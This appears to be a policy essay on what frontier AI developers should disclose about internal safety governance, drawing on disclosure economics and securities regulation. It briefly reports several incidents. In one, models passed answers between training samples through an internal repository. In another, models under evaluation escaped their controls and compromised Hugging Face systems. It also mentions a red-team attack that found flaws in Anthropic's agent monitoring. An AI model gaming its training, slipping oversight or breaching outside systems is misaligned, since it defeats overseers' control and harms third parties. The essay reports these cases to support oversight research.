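# What AI developers should be required to disclose about their internal safety governance

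## Internal safety governance and why outsiders cannot see it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Before such a company trains, uses or sells a new model, someone inside it has to decide that doing so is safe enough. Internal safety governance is the people, bodies, rules and records the company uses to make that decision. It determines who may approve a release, who can object, and what happens after someone breaks a safety rule.

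AI companies designed their own internal safety governance, and outsiders mostly learn about it from what the companies choose to publish. California's SB 53 and similar laws elsewhere now require some disclosure. The dispute is over what else companies should have to disclose and how to check it.

### The parts

A developer's safety framework is its written policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does at each level of risk. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model is at "High" if it would significantly increase the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and at "Critical" if it would open a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for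 a Critical model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies more on argument. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that covers its public models and some internal ones and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The policy also has a table with one column for the safeguards Anthropic plans and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to meeting the industry column on its own, so anyone who quotes the policy as a promise needs to check which column the words come from. They also need to check the date, because five versions took effect between February and July 2026.

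The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both help approve releases. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who also interprets the policy and receives reports of breaches.

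The boards sit above them. OpenAI's board has a safety and security committee that can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Anthropic normally informs its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, of an approval after the fact, along with staff criticisms of the Risk Report. It needs their explicit approval only when its case rests heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger other AI systems already pose.

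Safety staff run the tests and write the reports that everyone above them relies on. Outsiders can struggle to establish even whether a given team exists. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a dispute over this. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remains. A dated filing with the team's size and the name of its head would probably have settled the dispute quickly.

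Safety governance also includes rules for internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, explain why internal deployment should have its own rules. Developers use their models to do AI research, write code and generate training data. A model with hidden faults, or one that an attacker has tampered with, could skew safety research or poison the data that trains its successor.

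The existing rules are patchy. OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to an internal-only agent if the agent is a substantial step up in capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document of May 2026, covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Anthropic commits to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. The 30 days run from Anthropic's own determination, and outsiders cannot tell whether that determination came late.

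Training is even less settled. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but it was still working out the framework for doing so.

OpenAI's incident response plan has the usual stages: detecting a problem, grading its severity, investigating the cause, and working out whether the company must tell a regulator. OpenAI told the public about some incidents later. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company had revealed six cases of misbehaviour by its models, the earliest from the previous October. In one, models used an internal software repository to pass answers between training samples that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

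OpenAI announced a disclosure procedure at the same time. Any employee may flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI will publish within six business days if it considers the case ready for disclosure, and within twelve if the case needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer. The deadline therefore depends on how the company classifies the case.

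The last part is the channel for employees to raise objections. OpenAI employees can report suspected violations of the Preparedness Framework under a separate policy on raising concerns, and under the new incident procedure an employee whose request for disclosure was rejected can go to senior leadership. Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. Staff can take complaints about the officer to a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not. Anthropic chooses whether to notify the public, so a reader of the policy knows that the channel exists but not whether anyone has used it.

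### One release decision

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is much better than its predecessor at finding flaws in software, and wants to sell access to it. Under its Preparedness Framework, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper research.

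If the model has reached High, staff write a Safeguards Report listing the ways the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, how well those work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or judge the safeguards insufficient and propose others. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and the board's committee can review it.

The table compares what OpenAI commits to writing down with what it commits to publishing. The commitment to justify the final decision in writing comes from the newer compliance document.

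| Step | Record inside the company | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Capabilities Report | Scope and results for major releases, possibly redacted or summarised |
| Ruling on the threshold | The group's decision and reasons | Usually the outcome, through the published results |
| Safeguards check | Safeguards Report | Information on the safeguards, if the model is past High |
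| The group's recommendation | The recommendation and reasons | No promise to publish; employees may request a summary |
| Final decision | Written justification for accepting the risk | The release, and OpenAI's reasoning for it |
| Board review | None promised | No promise to publish |

The company's publication duties do not cover internal disagreement. If the advisory group recommended against a release and the chief executive went ahead, the company would have to publish its reasoning for the release, written by those who favored it, but its framework does not promise to publish the group's advice alongside. The duties apply to major deployments, so the company also need not disclose that the group stopped a model or that the board sent one back. Outsiders who want to know whether the process ever blocks a release can therefore see only the approvals.

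Part of this happened with a real model in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted on August 18, mentioned preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and was preparing a new version of the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, reported that Astra does meet the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

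This went well beyond the framework, which did not require OpenAI to announce a rating before a release. But the company chose the timing and wording, and the framework gives outsiders no right to see the Capabilities Report behind the rating.

### The information gap and who wants it closed

The further people are from a model's testing, the less they know about its risks. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones with all staff who have regular clearance. The public version can leave out trade secrets, private details, material Anthropic cannot legally publish, and anything an attacker could exploit. Anthropic marks each cut and aims to explain it briefly, which helps. But its policy requires a full outside review only if the Trust requests one, or if a report on a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research is so heavily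 redacted that readers could not judge its conclusions.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry, including safety practices and testing before release. Outsiders can learn more about a model once it is publicly released, because they can test it, but this reveals little about the developer's governance. For example, testing cannot show whether an engineer raised an objection and was overruled.

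Governments want to know how developers govern safety internally because they cannot write sensible rules without that information. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulation's main task, at least for now, is to help policymakers and the public understand how large the risks are. They propose that regulators look at a developer's procedures and activities as a whole. Some of what matters, such as watching for insiders who might sabotage safety-critical systems, is not a property of any model.

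Customers and investors have money at stake. A business that builds its product on a model needs to know how likely the developer is to withdraw or restrict it. Internal safety governance also produces decisions that are costly for shareholders, such as OpenAI's decision to pause its largest training run.

People who may be harmed are in the weakest position, since many of them have no dealings with the developer. OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and the victims need not be customers. Fried and Sabin describe a milder incident in which OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their intended controls and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The harm came from a test inside OpenAI, and nothing OpenAI publishes when it releases a model would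 have warned Hugging Face.

### What a disclosure can establish

A company can disclose that a rule exists, that it followed the rule, or that the rule works. These claims need different evidence, and readers can easily mistake proof of one for proof of another.

Anthropic once had a rule that it would test its models every three months. Outsiders could see the rule in the published policy, and they could learn whether the company had followed it because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy. The entry for October 2024 lists several lapses. The latest round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval to six months. The longer interval may well have been sensible,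 but the change shows that a developer can improve its compliance record by loosening the rule.

The missing techniques matter more than the three days because they affect whether the rule works. A test that draws out less than a model can do may pass a dangerous model, even if the test runs on schedule. Charnock and colleagues cite a clearer example. David Rein, of the nonprofit evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Only someone trying to defeat the monitoring could find them, since a log could have shown only that it was running.

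Anthropic's policy provides for a yearly third-party review of whether the company followed its procedures, but the review does not cover whether those procedures were effective. The Risk Reports do discuss how well safeguards work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls the reports a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

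How information leaves the company also affects how much outsiders learn. Companies publish only summaries because competitors and attackers can read anything made public. Confidential filings to a regulator, such as the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk under SB 53, can include more detail. In an inspection, an outsider examines the company's records, staff or systems directly.

Requiring a developer to file a statement changes who reads it but does not ensure that it is true. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody outside can check. They think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record can later harm the company. That seems too optimistic, since a false record does harm only once somebody compares it with the facts. For a model that is never released, that comparison requires an inspection, a leak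 or an accident.

Outside inspection is feasible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks of internal deployment. But they did so voluntarily, and an inspector without a right of access depends on the company to grant it again.

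## Whether companies would disclose enough without a rule

AI developers that let evaluators in or publish how they handle safety usually do so by choice. One line of economic theory implies that voluntary disclosure is enough. If a company doesn't disclose its quality, people will assume the worst, so every company with anything good to show will show it. In this process, which economists call unraveling, the best company discloses first, which makes the remaining silent companies look worse, so the best of those discloses next, and so on. If this worked for internal safety governance, a disclosure rule would add little except paperwork.

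### The unraveling argument

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a seller with sealed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie. If the seller says a box has at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it has exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty. Grossman proved that this reasoning holds even for a monopolist who will never see the same customers again, the kind of seller with the most reason to mislead.

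Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, published the same year, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold any fact about a product but cannot misstate one. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

Suppose each developer's safety governance has a quality between 0 and 1, with companies spread evenly across that range. Each company knows its own quality and can prove it for free. The audience, such as customers or investors, credits a company that discloses with its actual quality and credits every silent company with the average quality of the silent ones. Each company wants as much credit as it can get.

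If every company starts out silent, each gets the average, 0.5. Companies above 0.5 would do better by disclosing, so they do. The remaining silent companies range from 0 to 0.5 and get 0.25 each, so those above 0.25 disclose too. Each round halves the silent group, and after seven rounds it contains less than 1% of companies.

The process cannot stop at any threshold above zero. Suppose every company below some threshold T stays silent. Their average quality is T/2. A company just below T would get almost T by disclosing but only T/2 by staying silent, so it discloses and the threshold falls.

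The argument that companies would disclose enough without a rule still depends on a law against lying. Grossman assumed that sellers cannot lie, and asked what a duty to disclose would add to a ban on lying. Someone who thinks AI developers need no disclosure rule should therefore want penalties for false statements and some way of detecting them.

### When disclosure has a cost

Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, showed that unraveling stops partway if disclosure costs something. The cost could be the price of an outside check, or the value of what competitors learn. Call it c, and measure it in the same units as credit, so that a company of quality q gets q − c if it discloses. Companies below T stay silent and get T/2. The company exactly at T has to be indifferent between the two, so:

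T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

If the cost of disclosure, c, is 0.2, every company below 0.4 stays silent, which is 40% of them. The company at 0.4 gets 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it discloses and 0.2, the average quality of the silent group, if it doesn't. The silent share is twice the cost because each additional company that goes silent raises that average, which makes silence more attractive to the next company up. Once c reaches 0.5, even the best company gains nothing by disclosing.

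Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, that disclosure moves credit between companies without adding to the total, because the audience's estimates are right on average. In the example, 60% of companies pay 0.2 each to disclose, an average of 0.12 across the industry, with no gain to the group. Before knowing their own quality, all the companies would prefer to commit never to disclose. An industry might therefore lobby against disclosure even if most of its members govern safety well.

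How much an AI developer loses by disclosing information depends partly on whether it is ahead of its competitors. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic thereby warned the people who could fix the software, but it also told competitors that it had built a model capable of finding such vulnerabilities.

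Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models this disclosure problem formally. In the model, a laboratory finds verifiable evidence that its system has a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, defenders take precautions and an accident becomes less likely. However, dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research, which makes an accident more likely. A laboratory that really is ahead has the most to lose from this, so it withholds warnings more often.

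In Ding's numerical example, 18% of the advanced laboratories with such evidence publish it, compared with 28% of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. A larger reward for reporting raises those publication rates to 33% and 50%. But the rival then speeds up after every warning, and the warnings increase the risk of an accident instead of reducing it.

The same example counts against requiring laboratories to publish warnings. When reporting is voluntary, the rival discounts a warning because it knows that leaders tend to keep quiet. If every laboratory with evidence had to publish, 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, which is above the 60% threshold at which the rival gains by speeding up. The rival would always speed up, and the chance of an accident would be 0.2 percentage points higher than if nobody could publish a warning. The example shows that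 more public disclosure can increase the risk, but Ding chose the numbers for illustration, so they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in practice.

I would not apply this result to most facts about governance. A rival learns almost nothing about a developer's technical progress from the name of the person who approves releases. It would learn more from hearing that the board had stopped a model because of its cybersecurity capabilities.

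### When outsiders cannot tell whether evidence exists

Unraveling can also stop when disclosure costs the company nothing. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) offered two theories of why managers withhold information that competitors could not use. In the better-known one, outsiders don't know whether the manager has any information, so a company with a bad result can pass for one with no result.

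Let p be the share of companies that have evidence of their quality. The others, a share of 1 − p, have nothing to show, and their average quality is 0.5. Among companies with evidence, those below T keep quiet. They make up a share pT of all companies, and their average quality is T/2. The credit for silence is the average over both groups, and the company at the threshold must be indifferent, so:

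T = [(1 − p)/2 + pT²/2] / [(1 − p) + pT]

Multiplying out gives pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is:

T = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

The silent share, (1 − p) + pT, simplifies to √(1 − p).

If three quarters of companies have evidence, T is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75, or one third, and half of all companies are silent. Half of the silent companies are hiding a poor result, and the other half have no evidence to disclose. The audience knows these proportions but cannot tell the two groups apart, so it rates every silent company at one third. On average, this underrates the companies without evidence, whose average quality is one half.

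Even if only a few companies have no evidence to disclose, many others can withhold theirs by staying silent too. If 99% of companies have evidence, 10% of all companies still stay silent, and nine in ten of those are withholding evidence.

### Choosing not to test

Dye's model takes as given which companies have evidence, but AI developers can affect this by choosing which tests to run. A developer may prefer not to run a test because a bad result can trigger duties, such as the safeguards OpenAI requires for a model rated High. A bad result also leaves a record that a court might later see.

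A disclosure rule can lead companies to test less. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) showed that a seller may test and reveal everything when disclosure is voluntary, yet avoid testing when the law requires it to publish any results. Buyers don't believe a seller who claims not to have tested when disclosure is voluntary, but they do when it is mandatory, because the seller would have had to publish any results.

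This can happen with the earlier numbers. Suppose that three quarters of companies can run a test at a cost of 0.1, and the rest cannot test at all. When disclosure is voluntary, a company that stays silent gets credit of one third. A company that tests can publish a result above one third and hide anything lower, so its expected credit is 5/9, or about 0.56. Testing therefore raises its expected credit by about 0.22, which is more than the test costs, so every company that can test does.

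If a rule requires companies to publish any test results they have, a company that publishes nothing must not have tested, so it earns the average quality of untested companies, 0.5. A company that tests also expects to earn 0.5, but it spends 0.1 on testing. No company tests, so the results that the rule was supposed to make public are never produced.

Real developers would still run some tests, because they use the results to fix their models. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguished information that only changes the price from information that can make the product more valuable. Society may lose nothing when developers skip tests that only reveal price information, since those tests cost money and only change who gains from the sale. Safety tests mostly provide the second kind of information. But a developer has less reason to look for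 risks to strangers than for faults that would annoy its customers, so tests for those risks are the most likely to disappear.

The obvious fix is to require companies to run the test as well as disclose the result. A rule that requires companies to disclose written objections from safety staff similarly gives managers a reason to handle objections by phone, unless it also requires companies to record those objections. This problem doesn't arise for facts that exist whether or not anyone writes them down, such as who has the authority to approve a release.

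### Whether people distrust silence

The argument so far assumes that the audience reasons perfectly. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested that assumption in the laboratory. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, but could not lie about it. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and senders earned more when the guesses were high. In theory, a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1.

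Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed that the withheld numbers were higher than they were. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average, so withholding unfavourable numbers made sense.

Even a minority of trusting people can stop the unraveling. Suppose a share s of the audience is trusting and gives any silent company 0.5, while the rest reason correctly and give it T/2. If companies care about their average credit, the threshold T is s/(1 + s). When a third of the audience is trusting, the worst quarter of companies can stay silent.

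Players in a laboratory experiment have little at stake, and a bank's procurement team is probably harder to fool. But the finding about feedback is discouraging for AI safety, because players can learn after each round what was withheld, while people outside an AI company may not find out for years, if ever.

Evidence from consumer markets is mixed. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) uses sales data from New York supermarkets to study salad dressing before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Under the voluntary system, all the low-fat dressings had labels and most of the high-fat ones did not, which is roughly what the theory predicts if unraveling stops partway. After labels became compulsory, sales of the dressings with the most fat fell significantly. If shoppers had already treated a missing label as a sign of high fat,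 they would have learned little from the new labels. This market should have been an easy case for voluntary disclosure, because labels are cheap to print and a laboratory can measure fat.

In the 1990s, American health plans could choose whether to release standard measures of their quality, and many did not. Jin (2005), in *Competition and Disclosure Incentives*, found that plans used disclosure to set themselves apart from competitors, and that the average disclosure rate was lower in highly competitive markets. More competition between AI developers may therefore not bring more openness.

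Evidence from restaurants in Los Angeles County is more favorable to voluntary disclosure. From 1998, restaurants there received a hygiene grade card after each inspection. Some cities required them to display the card, while others made display optional. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose under both systems and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. It also estimated that the cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

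Later research has discredited that last figure. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data and found the same apparent improvement in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before the grade cards were introduced, so illness would have fallen anyway.

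The result for voluntary display is still useful, but it depended on a public inspector. Customers knew that every restaurant had a grade, what the grades meant, and that an inspector had assigned them, so they could easily judge a restaurant that didn't display its grade. AI developers have no equivalent of the grade card.

### How far the assumptions hold for AI developers

Unraveling, in which companies disclose voluntarily because silence looks like bad news, can happen only if outsiders can verify the facts and the audience knows the company has them. The audience must also distrust silence, agree on which answers are better, and be able to reward or punish the company. Disclosure must also place little burden on the company. These conditions hold for some facts about AI developers' safety governance but not for others.

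An outsider with the right records could verify many of the facts, such as who approved a release or how many people work on safety. But outsiders rarely have those records, so even a simple fact can stay in dispute, as happened with OpenAI's preparedness team. Even with those records, nobody could confirm that a company has a strong safety culture, which is like Grossman's example of a doctor who claims to be the best in the world.

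Grossman proposed warranties as a substitute for disclosure when facts are too costly to verify. A seller can offer to pay the buyer if the product fails, and buyers can distrust any seller who refuses. This works for cars but works badly for severe AI risks, because the victims may never have bought anything from the developer and the damage could exceed what the developer can pay.

Outsiders can tell that a company is withholding some kinds of facts but not others. Every developer knows who approves its releases, so a refusal to say would look odd. But outsiders don't know whether a chief executive has ever overruled the safety staff. If both say nothing, a company where this happened twice looks the same as one where it never happened. Milgrom's result assumes that a buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". For events inside a company, that would take access to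 its records.

Long reports create a related problem. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. If a company of average quality has ten facts about itself, each scored at random between 0 and 1, and presents the best three, their expected average is 0.82. A reader who knows how the company chose them can correct for this, but one who takes them as typical will greatly overrate the company.

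People also disagree about which answers are good. A developer that reports three overruled objections might have reckless managers or staff who feel free to object. Many reported incidents could mean unsafe models or careful monitoring. Investors may dislike a long pause in training that safety researchers would welcome. An audience that disagrees about which answer is worst cannot assume the worst when a developer stays silent.

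A company can name the head of its safety team at almost no risk, but publishing the details of a safeguard could help an attacker or a competitor. Some facts are also embarrassing or legally risky to disclose, and these are often the ones outsiders most need.

The audience's power to react may be the weakest point. Suppose a company gives the audience's opinion weight w, so that it gains w times the credit it receives. The threshold then becomes 2c/w. At full weight, a cost of 0.2 kept 40% of companies silent, but at half weight it keeps 80% silent. Large customers can take their business elsewhere and investors can sell, but someone harmed by a model they never used can do neither. Hugging Face, for example, had no purchase to withhold when OpenAI's models compromised its systems.

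The table applies these points to five facts about a developer.

| Fact | Could an outsider with access check it? | Do outsiders know the company has it? | What to expect without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may approve a release | Yes | Yes | Most developers will say |
| Number of safety staff | Yes, once the company defines the term | Yes | Companies with large teams will say |
| Times leaders overruled safety advice | Yes, if staff kept records | No | Silence |
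| Results of a test for dangerous capabilities | Yes, by repeating the test | Only if they know it ran | Selective publication |
| How well internal monitoring works | Yes, by attacking it | Often not | General assurances |

Opponents of a rule can reply that companies do volunteer bad news. OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehaviour by its models and announced that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. Smith notes that managers in other industries also disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. More generally, *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) treats every obstacle or incentive to disclose as a single cost or benefit that only the company can see, and shows that uncertainty about this cost can lead companies to disclose unfavourable news systematically. But a company that publishes one bad result because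 doing so benefits it may still be withholding another.

Grossman concluded that governments have no reason to encourage disclosure when it costs nothing, but advised "extreme caution" because the result fails when disclosure is costly. Grossman also saw a use for disclosure laws when buyers don't know what to ask. A house can have more possible defects than any buyer could list, so it is cheaper to make the seller reveal the known ones. Outsiders looking at an AI developer are in a similar position, since they cannot ask for a dissenting memo they don't know exists.

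A broad duty can lead companies to disclose too much, though. Grossman pointed to American securities law, which requires a company issuing new stock to disclose every fact that is material to a buyer. When something goes wrong, buyers can sue over whatever the company left out. To protect themselves, companies disclose so much irrelevant information that the disclosures no longer help buyers tell a good company from a bad one. A short list of specific questions would avoid much of this problem. It would also make a company's silence easier to interpret, since everyone would know that the company had been asked.

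## What securities regulation shows about compulsory disclosure

For about ninety years, American securities law has required companies to disclose facts about themselves. Grossman complained that it leads them to bury buyers in irrelevant detail. But it also has provisions that deal with silence, vague answers and lies, and economists have studied what happened when Congress or the regulator extended it. Since 2023 it has also required companies to describe how their boards oversee a technical risk, cybersecurity, which is close to what a rule for AI developers would require.

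### The parts of the system

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first register them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and give buyers a prospectus describing the business and its risks. It must then file an annual report on Form 10-K, quarterly reports on Form 10-Q, and a Form 8-K within four business days of certain events. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) explain in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that some events, such as bankruptcy, trigger an 8-K automatically, while others do so only if the company judges them important enough. Because these reports are compulsory, the company can't choose when to publish or stop after a bad year, as it could if reporting were voluntary.

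The questions are standard too. Regulation S-K is a numbered list of items that covers most of what a filing must contain outside the financial statements, such as legal proceedings (Item 103) and the main risks (Item 105). Readers can find the answer to a given question in the same place in every company's report, and can see when one is missing. This makes it harder for a company to withhold bad news by staying silent, because once it must report whether something happened, leaving it out amounts to a false answer.

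Many disclosure requirements cover only material facts. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with uncertain events, in that case a merger that the company had denied negotiating. The Court weighed the event's probability against its size, so even a 5% chance of losing half the company's value could be material.

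A company must disclose a material fact if a specific disclosure rule requires it, or if leaving it out would make something else the company said misleading. Otherwise the company can generally stay silent, even if the fact is material.

Congress added personal responsibility in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to each certify that they have read every annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that they have evaluated the procedures that bring information up to them. Signing makes it harder for them to claim later that nobody told them about a problem. They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls. Section 906 requires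 a further certification and makes a knowingly false one a crime.

Section 404 comes closest to testing whether governance works. Each year, management must assess whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate, are effective. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also test the controls and give a separate opinion. If a control requires two people to approve every large payment, the auditor considers whether that would catch a false payment, then checks a sample of payments for the second signature. Anthropic's yearly outside review, by contrast, covers only whether the company followed its procedures. However, a section 404 audit is about the accounts, so the auditor has no reason to look at how a company decides that a model is safe to release.

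The last part is a safe harbour that, since 1995, has protected companies from private lawsuits over their forecasts and plans. It applies if the company labels them as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the person suing cannot prove that the speaker knew they were false. Without it, companies would say less about the future. The safe harbour does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, so Anthropic could not rely on it for its prospectus.

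The safe harbour matters for anyone drafting an AI rule because much of a safety framework consists of statements about the future, such as "We will add safeguards before releasing a High model." A company can gain the safe harbour's protection for such statements by surrounding them with warnings. That protection does not extend to a statement about the past, such as "We tested the safeguards on 3 May and they failed twice," which is either true or false.

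Filings also carry legal weight that a blog post often lacks. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) notes that a false or incomplete 10-K can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or criminal charges. The SEC brought 583 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2024 and obtained $8.2 billion in financial remedies, though those figures cover all of its enforcement work, not only disclosure.

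### The dispute over whether companies need forcing

Some economists doubted that compulsory disclosure was necessary. George Stigler argued in 1964 that the SEC had done little for buyers of new shares. George Benston found that many companies had published accounts voluntarily before the law required them to. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel accepted in 1984 that companies might disclose too little when some of the benefit goes to others. But they argued that a company that needs capital has to persuade investors anyway, and they doubted that anyone had shown the mandate to be worth its cost.

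John Coffee answered in the same year that information about companies is a public good. An analyst who finds a fact can't capture its full value, because others trade on it too, so analysts do too little research. They also waste effort finding the same facts. A mandate makes the company, which already has the facts, supply them once to everybody. Coffee also pointed out that managers' interests can differ from shareholders'. For example, managers who plan to buy the company cheaply don't want to publicise good news.

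Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer formally modeled the case for mandatory disclosure in 2000. In their model, one company's disclosure helps investors value other companies, but the disclosing company ignores this benefit. Suppose it costs an AI developer 4 to report how it handles staff objections. Customers would pay the developer 3 more for this. They could also compare nine other developers against the report, which is worth 0.5 to them per developer, or 4.5 in total. The report would be worth 7.5 altogether, but the developer does not publish it because it would spend 4 and get back only 3.

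*The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation* (Leuz and Wysocki 2015), a review of the research, extends the same reasoning to governance. When one company discloses how it is governed, outsiders gain a benchmark for judging managers at other companies. This seems a better argument for disclosure by AI developers than the one about share prices, because there are few frontier developers and outsiders know little about what is normal among them.

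The theory still does not show that a mandate is always worthwhile. Admati and Pfleiderer found that requiring a minimum standard of disclosure improves welfare in some cases but not others. Whether it does depends on the size of the costs and the spillovers, which have to be measured.

### What happened when rules came in

The early evidence mostly favoured the doubters. Stigler compared new share issues before and after the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 and found little difference in how they performed relative to the market. Returns on new issues did vary less after the laws, which supporters took to mean that investors could now judge risky companies better. Opponents replied that risky companies had turned to private lenders, where the rules did not apply.

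The effects of the 1930s securities laws are hard to measure because the laws covered every exchange-listed company at once, in the middle of the Depression, leaving no unaffected listed companies for comparison. Leuz and Wysocki describe a later study in which Robert Daines and Charles Jones used companies outside the exchanges as the comparison. Daines and Jones found that listed shares became easier to trade, often more so for companies that had already been disclosing voluntarily. The law may have made those companies' existing disclosures more believable, or it may not have caused the change. If it did make them more believable, it would be worth requiring AI developers to publish even what they already publish voluntarily.

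In 1964 Congress extended the disclosure rules to larger companies whose shares traded over the counter, through dealers rather than on an exchange. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen compared these companies with similar listed ones that the rules already covered. From the time the law was proposed until it took effect, shares in the most affected companies beat the comparison group by 11.5% to 22.1%. They rose about 3.5% more in the weeks around the news that each company had begun to comply. The companies' operating performance also improved, and the three economists suggested that disclosure had made managers focus on shareholders' interests. Part of the gain may have been money that insiders would otherwise have kept.

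Robert Battalio and colleagues challenged this in 2011. A dealers' association already required most of the companies to send their shareholders certified accounts, so the law should have given investors less new information than it seemed to. The researchers measured how much a company's shares rose when it announced a move to the New York Stock Exchange. If the 1964 law had raised the value of over-the-counter companies, that rise should have been smaller afterwards, but it did not shrink significantly. Leuz and Wysocki think the question is still open, since the SEC's rules may have been stricter or better enforced than the association's.

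A rule for much smaller companies had a harsher effect. Until 1999 a company could have its shares quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic price service, without filing anything with the SEC. The new rule, phased in over the twelve months to June 2000, removed any company that did not file. Bushee and Leuz (2005) found in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* that more than 2,600 companies, 76% of that part of the market, left for the Pink Sheets, a less regulated service where shares were harder to sell.

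The shares of companies that stayed and began filing became easier to trade, but their price fell around the announcements, so investors apparently expected the rule to hurt these companies on balance. The companies that had been filing all along did best, as their shares rose and became easier to trade even though the rule required nothing new of them. This is the kind of spillover Admati and Pfleiderer described, if the small Nasdaq companies used for comparison were a fair match.

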